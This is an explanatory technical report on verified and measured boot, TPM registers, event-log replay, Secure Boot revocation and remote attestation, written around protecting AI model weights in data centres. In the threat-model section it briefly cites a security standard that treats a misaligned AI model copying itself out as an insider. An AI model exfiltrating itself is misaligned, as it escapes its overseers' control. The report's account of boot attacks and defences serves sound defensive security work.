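# Verified and measured boot for AI accelerators, authorisation servers and workstations, and the records they leave

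## Background: the machines, the attackers and the two kinds of boot

Verified boot and measured boot are two ways of checking a computer's software while the computer starts. In verified boot, each program in the start-up sequence checks the digital signature on the next program and halts if the check fails. UEFI Secure Boot, a standard feature of PCs and servers, is the best-known form. In measured boot, each program records a fingerprint of the next program and then runs that program, whatever the fingerprint is. The computer can later send those records to another machine in a signed statement, a step called attestation.

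Both methods address the old problem that a machine someone has tampered with can report that it is healthy. A scanner that checks a server for tampering reads every file through the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system can show the scanner the old, clean copy of a file while the machine runs the altered one. Moving the scanner to a lower layer does not solve this, because an intruder may control that layer too. The solution is to take fingerprints of the software before any of the attacker's code runs, and to keep them where that code cannot reach them.

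### Hashes, signatures and the chain of trust

The fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number computed from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function for start-up checks, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so this short number can identify a large program. A measurement is a hash that a machine takes of code or configuration before using it.

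A hash can show that a file is unchanged but not who made it, so the publisher adds a digital signature. The publisher holds two linked keys, one private and one public, and computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Forging a signature without the private key would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. A device that stores this one public key can check every future release from the publisher.

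A computer starts in stages. When it is switched on, the processor runs its boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. The boot ROM loads the firmware, the low-level software that prepares memory and devices. The firmware loads a boot loader from disk, the boot loader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts drivers and services. Each stage has complete control over the next, so an altered stage can alter everything that follows, and a check is useful only if an intact earlier stage performs it. A sequence in which every stage checks or records the next is called a chain of trust.

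The chain starts with the boot ROM, because nothing runs before it that could check it. This is the root of trust, the hardware or unchangeable code that everyone has to trust without a check. Designers keep it small and often burn a hash of the manufacturer's public key into the chip beside it. The protection that stops an attacker from changing the root of trust also stops the manufacturer from repairing it.

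That drawback became pressing in December 2026. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement does not name the algorithms. It says the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that three US agencies judged the discoveries to pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Start-up checks are nonetheless harder to fix than most software. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult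 to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". The agency's checklist, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reproduces, allows for replacing hardware already in service where necessary. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out NIST's plan for moving products to new signature algorithms.

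If manufacturers sign firmware with any of the weak algorithms, an attacker who could exploit the weakness could sign a malicious version, and verified boot would accept it. Measured boot would still record the correct hash of that version, because hashes do not depend on the same mathematics. However, the signature on the statement that carries the hash to another machine might well depend on that mathematics.

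### One altered boot loader, two kinds of boot

Suppose a server's disk holds a vendor-signed boot loader whose hash begins 3f9a. An intruder replaces it with an altered copy that steals the disk password and has a hash beginning c71e, and then the server restarts.

Under verified boot, the firmware reads the altered boot loader into memory, computes its hash, c71e, and checks it against the vendor's signature. The signature is valid only for 3f9a, so the check fails and the altered boot loader never runs. The server stays down or starts from a backup copy, and the intruder has caused an outage but gained no control.

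Under measured boot, the firmware also computes c71e. It adds the value to a register in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component whose registers software can add to but cannot overwrite until the machine restarts. Then it runs the altered boot loader, which controls the server and can corrupt the kernel. But the loader cannot remove c71e from the register, because the firmware put it there before running the loader. Later the server requests the key to an encrypted database. The machine that holds the key requires a signed copy of the register, finds that it does not match the reference value (the known-good measurement, here 3f9a) and withholds the key.

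Verified boot protects the server itself, while measured boot protects whatever other machines would entrust to it. They also fail in different circumstances. Suppose an intruder installs an old boot loader that has a known flaw but carries a genuine vendor signature. Verified boot accepts it unless someone has put that version on a list of revoked software. Measured boot records a hash that differs from the current version's, so a verifier, the party that checks the signed statement of measurements, can reject it. But measured boot blocks nothing by itself, and a company that collects measurements without comparing them gains only a record for later investigators. Measured boot also takes more work to run, because legitimate updates change the hash too. Someone has to supply new reference values before each release, or the key server will lock out healthy machines.

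Most serious deployments therefore use both verified and measured boot. Neither covers what happens after start-up, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in a running program and every start-up measurement will still be correct.

### What an attacker gains from each machine

An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. It has its own processors, memory and firmware, so it is more like a second computer inside the server than a component. While a model runs, the accelerator's memory holds its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, stealing the weights lets a thief avoid the cost of training, which for GPT-4 was a reported $78 million in computing. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run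 it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The weights of such a model run to terabytes, which makes them harder to smuggle out. Malicious accelerator firmware could read them from a place that the host's security software does not inspect, or corrupt a training run without being noticed.

An AI server contains many such small computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists accelerator cards, network cards, switches and their firmware among the things an operator has to trust, and notes that buyers have little leverage over the few vendors. It also names the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board for remote management, as part of a layer from which a compromise can spread across a cluster. Each of these devices needs its own start-up check, because a clean result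 for the main processor is little evidence that the BMC is sound.

An authorisation server decides whether a person or program may use a protected asset, and issues the key or credential. In OAuth, a common protocol for granting applications limited access to accounts, the term means only the server that issues access tokens. Here it also covers key management services and any other system that makes the decision and issues the credential. An attacker who controls one can issue valid credentials, and so has little need to break in anywhere else. Storage systems accept these credentials as they should, and the logs show an ordinary grant. However, such servers are few and can run a small, stable set of software, so it is realistic to hold them to a short list of known-good measurements.

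Workstations are the hardest of the three to keep uniform, because staff install software on them and carry them home. An attacker wants passwords, session tokens, and the ability to act as the employee once the employee has logged in. According to RAND, the LastPass breach began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch had come out. Start-up checks would not have caught this, since the flaw was in an application and the boot software was presumably intact. Attestation could have helped indirectly, by letting the company refuse connections from any computer it did not manage.

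### Three attackers

The remote intruder enters over the network through a software flaw or a stolen credential, then tries to gain administrator rights. Altering the boot loader or firmware is a way to keep access, and malicious firmware survives even a fresh installation of the operating system. Start-up checks are strongest against this attacker because the intruder can rewrite the disk but cannot change the boot ROM or roll back the TPM's registers unless the chips themselves have a flaw.

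An insider with administrator rights already has the access a remote intruder wants. An administrator may be able to switch Secure Boot off, add a new signing key to the machine's list of accepted keys, or install an old signed version. Editing the reference values does the most damage, because the altered machine then passes verification. Protection against insiders therefore depends heavily on who runs the verifier, and it is weaker if the same people administer both the verifier and the machines it checks. Companies have begun to define insiders broadly. Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also counts a misaligned AI model that tries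 to copy itself out as an insider.

An attacker with physical access can be a technician, a thief, or a worker at a factory or warehouse that handles the machine before delivery. They can open the case, replace the chip that stores the firmware, and listen to the signals between the processor and a separate TPM. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, lists two physical techniques among those that defenders neglect: tampering with hardware before installation, and measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer its keys. Some physical attacks are cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. The expensive ones target the root of trust itself, and start-up checks offer the least protection against them.

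A capable state can field all three at once. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations on the scale of 1,000 people working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion.

### RAND's security levels, and where developers stand

AI developers mostly describe their protection using the security levels in RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. RAND defined five levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system could plausibly stop. Each level has a benchmark set of measures, which includes those of the levels below it.

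| Level | Attackers it should stop | Benchmark measures that bear on start-up and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Devices with a root of trust that block malicious code |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights on servers only; all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Frequent comparison of systems with a known-good configuration; dedicated devices for weights |
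| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, which shields data in use from the host; hardware protection for monitoring logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key hardware; a completely isolated network for stored weights |

A root of trust appears at the bottom of the table because ordinary modern devices already have one. Proof of a machine's state matters more further up the table. RAND leaves insiders out of its SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL4, RAND stops trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware at critical points. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and confidential computing not yet ready for production.

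The plans have since become more concrete. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns that level into 262 controls and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that operators could build SL5 sites for running trained models with today's proven technology if they accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. SL5 is harder to reach for training, because researchers change the software constantly. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a root of trust and attestation inside the accelerator itself, and aims to make SL5 achievable for the leading laboratories by 2028 or 2029. No single standard had prevailed by the summer. At a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on RAND's SL3 controls, the SL5 draft and a framework from its own AI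 centre.

Practice lags behind the plans. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports her remark and Anthropic's admission in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. Anthropic maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. According to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report, a spokesman said the company had since delayed its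 next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and placed strict limits on the computers staff use for development. The reporting gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

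## Specifications: how measured and verified boot work

A server takes dozens of measurements before its operating system starts, but a typical TPM has only 24 registers to hold them. The *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets out which measurements go in which register. It comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM, and covers PCs, with some provisions for servers. The UEFI Forum, which standardises the interface between firmware and operating systems, sets the rules for Secure Boot separately. A machine can follow either set of rules without the other.

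### The extend rule

The TPM's registers are Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), and the specification's word for adding to one is "extend". Software hands the TPM a measurement, and the TPM computes

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || joins two values end to end. The result replaces the old value. The register always holds a single hash, however many measurements have gone into it.

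Because each new value is computed from the old one, extending measurement A and then B gives a different result from extending B and then A. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires firmware to keep the same sequence at every start unless something has changed. Otherwise an unchanged machine could produce a different value at each start, and any disk key tied to the old value would stay locked.

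A toy version illustrates the arithmetic, but it is insecure and no device uses it. It replaces the hash with the rule P' = (31P + m) mod 997, which multiplies the old register value P by 31, adds the measurement m, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The register starts at 0.

| Measurements, in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| 123, 456, 789 (normal start-up) | 123, 281, **527** |
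| 456, 123, 789 (same items, different order) | 456, 301, **150** |
| 123, 457, 789 (second item altered) | 123, 282, **558** |
| 123, 457, 758 (altered, last measurement chosen by the attacker) | 123, 282, **527** |

In the third row, changing the second measurement by one unit moves the final value from 527 to 558, so a verifier expecting 527 would detect the change. The last row shows an attack in which the altered second stage, already running, chooses the next measurement. It needs an m for which 31 × 282 + m leaves a remainder of 527 when divided by 997. Since 31 × 282 leaves 766, m is 527 − 766 + 997 = 758. The register then ends at 527, the value the verifier expects.

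With SHA-256 the attacker faces the same problem of finding an m such that H(altered PCR || m) equals the good value. Nobody knows a method that beats guessing, which would take around 2^256 attempts. The altered stage can extend the register any number of times, but it has no practical way to restore the good value, because its own hash went in before it ran and every later value depends on that hash.

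An attacker might instead try to reset the register to zero and extend the good measurements. To prevent this, the Trusted Computing Group requires the TPM and the main processor to reset together, so PCRs 0 to 15 return to their starting values only when the processor restarts from the first measuring code. Any software can reset PCRs 16 and 23, which exist for debugging and applications, so they are useless as evidence of how a machine started.

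The same problem affects the extra registers that systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, builds out of the TPM's general storage. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete these registers and recreate them at zero. To guard against this, systemd records each extra register's identity in PCR 9 and allows the first write only during early start-up. An intruder who recreates a register later cannot make that first write, and a register with looser rules would no longer match the identity in PCR 9.

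A TPM can keep a separate set of registers, called a bank, for each hash function it supports. Firmware is supposed to extend every active bank, but according to the documentation of Dasharo, an open-source firmware distribution, releases before 2026 had a component that updated only one. A verifier who reads a bank that the component skipped finds no record of the stages it measured. If nothing else writes to a register in that bank, an intruder could extend it with known-good measurements.

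### From power-on to the operating system

The table gives the standard allocation of PCRs. *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (Yao and Zimmer, 2020) offers a way to remember it, which is that even-numbered PCRs hold measurements of code and odd-numbered PCRs hold measurements of configuration data. PCRs 0 and 1 are for the computer's manufacturer, 2 and 3 are for third parties, and 4 and 5 are for the step that loads the operating system.

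| PCR | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's firmware code and its version |
| 1 | Firmware settings, boot order, processor microcode |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from add-in cards |
| 3 | Settings for those drivers |
| 4 | The boot loader, and each attempt to boot |
| 5 | The disk's partition table and boot loader settings |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | Secure Boot's state, keys and lists |
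| 8–15 | The operating system's own measurements |
| 17–22 | A second chain that can start without a reboot |

**Power-on.** The processor starts by running the first code that takes measurements, which the Trusted Computing Group calls the core root of trust for measurement. This code records its own version and a hash of the rest of the firmware in PCR 0 before jumping to that firmware. Machines with Intel Boot Guard first run a small module from Intel, which checks or measures the first block of firmware before that block runs.

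**Main firmware.** The firmware sets up memory and devices. It records the boot order and any microcode (corrections that a processor loads at start-up) in PCR 1. It records whether Secure Boot is on, and which keys Secure Boot accepts, in PCR 7. It must make the PCR 7 record before it runs any code that it cannot authenticate as the manufacturer's, so that a malicious driver from a network card cannot influence that record.

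**Add-in cards.** Cards often carry a driver that the server's main processor runs during start-up. The server's firmware measures the driver into PCR 2 and its settings into PCR 3. These measurements don't cover the firmware on an accelerator's own processors, which is a separate program. The server can ask the card for measurements of that firmware through SPDM, a protocol that devices use to identify themselves and report their state. The Trusted Computing Group recommends this step and said in its 2023 text that a later revision may make it compulsory.

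**Boot loader.** Before its first attempt to boot, the firmware extends a fixed value, the separator, into each of PCRs 0 to 7 to mark the end of its own measurements. The separator also lets the firmware keep a secret from code that runs later. The firmware ties the secret to the value a register had just before the separator, because later code cannot reproduce that value. The firmware then measures the boot loader into PCR 4 and starts it.

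**Operating system.** From this point, the operating system's developers decide what to record in each PCR. GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, records the commands it executes in PCR 8, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*. systemd uses PCR 11 for the kernel image and PCR 12 for the kernel's settings, and it records the machine's identity and a value derived from its disk encryption key in PCR 15. It also extends short words such as "leave-initrd" and "ready" as start-up proceeds. As with the separator, a key that its owner has tied to an early phase becomes unavailable once systemd extends the next word.

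On some processors, the chain in PCRs 17 to 22 can start later, while the machine is running, with trusted hardware taking the first measurement. Only that hardware can reset PCR 17, and the TPM is the only link between this chain and the earlier one. A verifier that relies on the later chain has less need to trust the firmware that ran at power-on.

Real firmware departs from this scheme. Dasharo's documentation describes machines that run two open-source firmware projects one after the other. The first, coreboot, follows conventions inherited from Chromebooks and measures its own stages into PCR 2, where the standard puts third-party code. A verifier that checked only PCR 0 on such a machine would miss them. As of September 2025, the version string that belongs in PCR 0 was empty. An administrator therefore cannot derive reference values from the standard alone and needs values specific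 to the model and firmware release.

### The event log and its replay

A PCR value that differs from its reference value doesn't show which of the twenty or so measured items changed. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log in ordinary memory, with one entry for each measurement. Each entry records the register, the type of event, the hash, and usually some descriptive data such as a setting's name and value.

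The log is kept in ordinary, unprotected memory, so any intruder who controls the operating system can rewrite it. To detect this, the verifier replays the log. It starts from the PCR's initial value, applies the extend rule to each hash in order, and compares the result with the value in the PCR.

In the earlier example, the intruder's boot loader has the hash c71e, while the vendor's has 3f9a. The firmware extended c71e into PCR 4 before the loader ran. Once in control, the intruder edits the log entry to read 3f9a. Replaying the edited log produces the value of a healthy machine, which does not match the register because the register's value came from c71e. In toy numbers, the log lists 123, 456 and 789 and replays to 527, while the register holds 558. Deleting or reordering entries also causes a mismatch. To avoid one, the intruder would need a different list of measurements that leads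 to the same PCR value, and SHA-256 makes finding such a list intractable. The verifier needs the true PCR values for this check, so the TPM signs them before they leave the machine.

Once the log has passed, the verifier can use its individual entries. Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) recommends this over demanding an exact PCR value, because some registers contain items that differ between identical machines or change from one start to the next. A company can require that Secure Boot is on, for example, and ignore everything else in PCR 7. The pattern of mismatches also helps with diagnosis. Yao and Zimmer give the example of PCRs 0 and 7 matching while PCR 1 does not, which means that someone changed the firmware settings. If only PCR 0 differs, someone has replaced the firmware. That is usually an ordinary update, but the verifier has to compare the new hash with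 the manufacturer's published values to distinguish it from an intruder's version.

One gap in replay that a verifier must allow for is that some of the descriptive text in the log isn't hashed, so the registers don't protect it. An intruder could relabel an entry without changing the result of the replay. The Trusted Computing Group treats the log as "valuable but untrusted information" and lets manufacturers store a hash of the whole log in the TPM. systemd avoids the problem for the kernel image by measuring each part's name and contents separately.

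The other gap is that malicious code can add misleading entries that still replay correctly. Suppose a malicious loader on a USB stick runs first, then extends the register with events suggesting that it failed and the machine moved on to the normal disk. The log matches the register because those events really were extended into it. But the loader still has its own entry, because the firmware measured it before running it. One unknown program anywhere in the log is therefore enough reason to reject the machine, and the Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to disregard code from boot attempts that appear to have failed.

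A failed replay often has a harmless cause. Some events happen after the operating system has collected its copy of the log, so the firmware puts them in a second table. The Linux kernel's *TPM Event Log* describes how Linux has to join the two without counting any event twice. Dasharo's documentation lists other causes, including older analysis tools that did not account for the different starting value of PCR 0 on Boot Guard machines, and logs containing placeholder hashes that never went into any register. An investigator who finds a mismatch should first try a current tool and a second machine of the same model.

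### Verified boot: the keys and the lists

UEFI Secure Boot uses four variables, which the firmware keeps in protected storage, to determine what may run. The descriptions below follow the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025).

| Variable | What it holds | Whose signature can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Key (PK) | One certificate, normally the computer maker's | The PK's owner |
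| Key Exchange Keys (KEK) | Certificates, normally from the maker and Microsoft | The PK's owner |
| Allow list (db) | Certificates and hashes of permitted boot software | Holders of a KEK, or the PK's owner |
| Revocation list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of forbidden boot software | Holders of a KEK, or the PK's owner |

The firmware uses only db and dbx to decide what runs, while the other two control who may edit them. Before starting a program, the firmware checks dbx. If dbx contains the program's hash or a certificate that validates its signature, the firmware blocks the program. Otherwise, it checks db and runs the program only if it finds a match there. The altered loader c71e matches neither list, so it does not run.

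Blocking a program does not always stop the machine from booting. If the firmware blocks the driver for a storage card, the card does not work, but the server can boot from another disk. The firmware's checks end with the boot loader, which then has to check the kernel. On Linux the first loader is usually shim, a small program that Microsoft signs. Shim carries an additional allow list, so Linux distributions can sign their own kernels without asking Microsoft to sign each one.

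Most PCs shipped with Microsoft certificates from 2011, which the industry is now replacing with 2023 versions. The Linux distribution Debian gives 26 June 2026 as the expiry date of the old certificate for third-party loaders such as shim. The UEFI Forum is planning for the expiry alongside a move to post-quantum signatures. On machines that also use measured boot, adding a certificate to db changes PCR 7, so the reference values must be updated.

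Secure Boot has weak points that follow from its design:

- The lists are only as trustworthy as the PK. Some vendors shipped machines with a test key as the PK, and the private halves of some of these keys had leaked. Anyone who holds such a key can rewrite all the lists below it. The NSA tells buyers to check new machines for this.
- A fast-boot setting can skip checks on components that have not changed or that the machine uses often.

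Secure Boot cannot report its own state to another machine, so an administrator could switch it off without anyone noticing. The firmware records in the TPM's PCR 7 whether Secure Boot was on, which lets another machine check. The NSA warns that some administrators wrongly assume Secure Boot is running because a machine has a TPM or an encrypted disk.

In PCR 7, the firmware records the Secure Boot settings and the db entry that approved each program, such as a certificate, but not the program's hash. If an intruder swaps the current boot loader for another that the same certificate covers, PCR 7 stays the same and only PCR 4 changes.

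### Revocation and rollback protection

That swap is a rollback attack when the other loader is an old version with a known flaw, as in the earlier example. Rollback protection is any method that makes a device refuse software it once accepted.

UEFI revokes flawed boot software by listing it in dbx. *Access to the UEFI Revocation List Files* describes the dbx update files that the UEFI Forum publishes. Each file is already signed with a Microsoft KEK, so an operating system can pass it to the firmware, which checks the signature and appends the new entries. A machine without the update keeps accepting the flawed software.

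Revoking flawed builds by hash can use up the small storage in firmware, because each build needs its own entry. After the BootHole flaw in GRUB, some older devices did not have enough memory for all the revocations. The NSA reports that the hashes needed to block the Windows boot loaders exploited by the BlackLotus malware also exceeded the space on many devices. Revoking the signing certificate takes only one entry, but it also blocks every good program that the certificate covers, possibly including a recovery disk that an administrator needs.

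Version counters avoid the space problem. The publisher puts a security version number inside the signed software, and the device stores a minimum number in hardware that can only count upwards. The device refuses anything below the minimum, which rises after a successful update, so one number can block hundreds of old builds. Once the minimum rises, a company cannot return to the previous release if the new one is faulty, so cautious operators wait some time after an update before raising it. Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, the documentation of a widely used start-up firmware for Arm processors, lists these counters among the critical data that a device should measure. A remote verifier can then check whether a device still accepts old versions.

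A verifier that relies on measurements can detect a rollback without a counter, but it has to remove the old version's hash from its reference values. If it still accepts every release the vendor has published, it will accept the rollback.

### What the measurements leave out

The Trusted Computing Group bars clock readings, fan speeds and serial numbers from the platform configuration registers (PCRs). Clock readings and fan speeds would change the register values at every start, and serial numbers would give every machine in a fleet its own reference value. PCRs 0 to 7 therefore identify the kind of machine that started and the software it started with, but not the individual machine.

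A manufacturer may let the owner choose which extra settings go into PCR 1, but the firmware must record that choice there too. The manufacturer may also let the owner turn measurement off entirely. The firmware must then disable the TPM, which leaves the verifier without evidence, and the verifier should treat this as a failure.

The boot record largely omits the BMC, the board's remote-management computer. The main firmware must try to detect the BMC and record details such as its type and version. The Trusted Computing Group recommends measuring the BMC's code if only the main firmware can update it. If others can update it too, the code is listed among the things the main firmware must measure, but the same clause adds "if measured". A good set of PCR values therefore may not cover the BMC. The values also don't reflect updates made after boot. If someone installs new firmware on a network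 card while the server is running, PCR 2 keeps the old measurement until the next restart.

Products leave further gaps. U-Boot, a boot loader common on small and embedded computers, measures the kernel and its start-up settings by default. According to U-Boot's *Measured Boot*, it measures the device tree, a file that describes the hardware to the kernel, only if the builder switches that on. The developers of systemd found that firmware on many real machines does not measure a set of tables that can pass credentials to the operating system, so systemd now measures the important ones itself. If any boot loader does not measure what it loads, the registers show that the loader ran but nothing about what came after it.

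The first measuring code is the root of trust for all these records, so a verifier has to assume several things about it:

- It runs first after every reset, and only the manufacturer can change it.
- It hashes the code that it is about to run, all of that code, and reports the true hash.
- It starts the TPM properly. If it cannot, it has to cut off access to the TPM or halt the machine, because otherwise later code could start the TPM and record whatever it liked.

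In the toy example, an intruder who has replaced this code can run any software and still extend 123, 456 and 789. The register ends at 527, the log replays correctly, and the TPM signs the result. The code's version number in PCR 0 does not prevent this, because the replacement can report the old number.

On Arm devices, the first measuring code is usually in the chip's permanent memory, and Trusted Firmware-A does not measure it, because it cannot change. On PCs, it is often in a flash chip on the board, which an attacker with the right equipment can rewrite. With Boot Guard, the processor checks or measures the first block before running it, so the verifier has to trust Intel's module and the manufacturer's settings instead of the flash chip. Boot Guard protects a machine only if the manufacturer configured the firmware for it.

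## Specifications and formal proofs: how attestation defeats spoofing

In attestation, the TPM or an equivalent part of a processor signs the PCR values, so an intruder who controls the operating system cannot change them on their way to the verifier. The signature alone does not show when the TPM signed, whether it is a genuine TPM, or which computer it is in. Each gap allows a different kind of spoofing.

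### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published it as RFC 9334. The document defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by handing over a key. In the earlier example of the altered boot loader, the server is the attester, and the machine that holds the database key is both verifier and relying party.

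The verifier depends on information from other parties. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that a device can measure and sign correctly. A reference value provider publishes known-good measurements, and the verifier's owner writes the policy for accepting them. An attacker who can edit any of these inputs does not need to break the cryptography. A cautious relying party can therefore require the verifier to attest to its own software first.

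The attester consists of the software being measured and the component that measures it and signs the result. The measured software must have no access to the signing key, or it could forge evidence about itself. A TPM can't serve as the measuring component alone, because it only records what the firmware sends it, so the verifier has to trust both the TPM and the firmware.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends it to the verifier, receives a signed result and can show that result to any number of relying parties. This saves work, but an intruder who alters the machine afterwards can keep using the result until it expires. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier for each decision. The relying party therefore sees the evidence, including firmware versions that would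 help an attacker choose an exploit.

### One exchange, in order

Suppose the server has just restarted and asks for its database key.

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before and that nobody could predict.
2. **Signed report.** The server passes the nonce to its TPM. The TPM signs the nonce and a hash of the requested PCRs with its attestation key, whose private half stays in the TPM. The server returns this report with the event log, which has no signature of its own.
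3. **Certificate chain.** The verifier has to know that the key belongs to a real TPM. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The manufacturer's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificates of individual devices. The verifier stores the root certificate in advance and checks each signature from there down to the device. NVIDIA's accelerators use a chain of the same general form.
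4. **Revocation check.** A signature from a stolen key still passes every mathematical test. The verifier therefore looks up each certificate in the chain on its issuer's list of withdrawn certificates.
5. **Log replay.** The verifier recomputes the PCRs from the log and compares them with the signed hash.
6. **Comparison.** It checks the individual log entries against reference values. The IETF is drafting a common file format for these values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, so that manufacturers can publish them in a form any verifier can read.
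7. **Decision.** The verifier reports the result, and the relying party applies its own policy. It may release the key, refuse it or grant limited access while someone investigates.

With most TPMs, the third step needs an extra link because the manufacturer certifies an endorsement key that identifies the TPM, while a separate attestation key signs the reports. A certificate authority, often the company's own, runs a test that succeeds only if both keys are in the same TPM, and then certifies the attestation key.

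Attackers can target the verifier, because it must parse data from a possibly hostile machine before it knows whether the signatures are good. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *TrustMee* that verifiers use large libraries for this, and that flaws in certificate parsing have let attackers run code remotely. A bug in the code for one brand of processor could corrupt results for every brand. The TrustMee prototype runs the code for each brand in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few privileges. For AMD processors, this added less than 3 milliseconds when the host accelerated the cryptography.

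### Four deceptions that these checks stop

**An edited log.** If the intruder rewrites the boot loader's log entry, log replay exposes the change, as in the earlier example.

An intruder could save a genuine report from the healthy server before altering the boot loader and submit it later. The verifier would reject it because it contains an old nonce. But a current nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements may be months old if the server has not restarted.

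Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces, signed timestamps and epoch identifiers. Signed timestamps need a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. Epoch identifiers are values that a central service broadcasts at intervals for every machine to include in its reports. The verifier then doesn't have to store a nonce for each machine, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts can pass off an old report as current.

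An intruder can write a program that imitates a TPM, with its own key and whatever register values the intruder chooses. The signature is valid for that key, but the manufacturer never certified the key, so the certificate chain fails. Cloud virtual machines often have TPMs that are software, with certificates from the cloud provider. A verifier that accepts those certificates is trusting the provider instead of a chip maker.

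An intruder may try to clone a healthy server's identity by copying its disk, name, serial number and certificate to another machine. The certificate is public, but without the matching private key the clone cannot sign the new nonce. If the manufacturer generates keys outside the device and copies them in, anyone who can read them on the way can make a perfect clone. Generating the key inside the chip avoids this, although the factory must still certify the right public key. If an attacker extracts a key from a chip, as researchers have done with some processors, only the revocation check can stop the clone, and only after someone discovers the theft.

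### The cuckoo attack

Suppose the intruder has altered the boot loader on server A and also owns server B, a machine of the same model running approved software. The verifier sends its nonce to A, and A forwards it to B. B's TPM signs the nonce together with B's register values, and A returns B's report and log as its own. The nonce is fresh, the signature comes from a genuine TPM with a valid certificate, the log replays correctly and every measurement matches. The verifier approves A, which then receives the database key.

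*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) named the cuckoo attack. When a person tries to check their own PC, malware on it passes each request to a distant machine with a real TPM, which also supplies the TPM's certificate if asked. Parno modelled in predicate logic which people, computers and chips the user has reason to trust. Analysing the model revealed the attack and suggested remedies, but Parno found no practical version of them fully satisfying.

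A company that installs its own servers is better placed than that lone user because it can record each TPM's public key at installation and link the key to one server. B's report then fails when A presents it. Birkholz and colleagues recommend something similar for laptops, because a manufacturer's certificate covers every healthy laptop the manufacturer made, and a company may want to admit only its own. But an intruder could still intercept the connection, claim to be server B and relay B's genuine reports. The verifier would then know that B is healthy, but not whether it is connected to B.

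### Binding the report to the channel

The remedy is to include the connection's own key in what the chip signs. Attestation reports have a field for data that the requesting software chooses. Software on the server creates a fresh key pair, keeps the private key in memory, and fills the field with

H(nonce || public key)

The verifier recomputes this hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received. The relying party then encrypts the database key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. If A relays B's report, the hash covers B's public key, so A cannot decrypt the reply. If A sends its own public key instead, the hash does not match.

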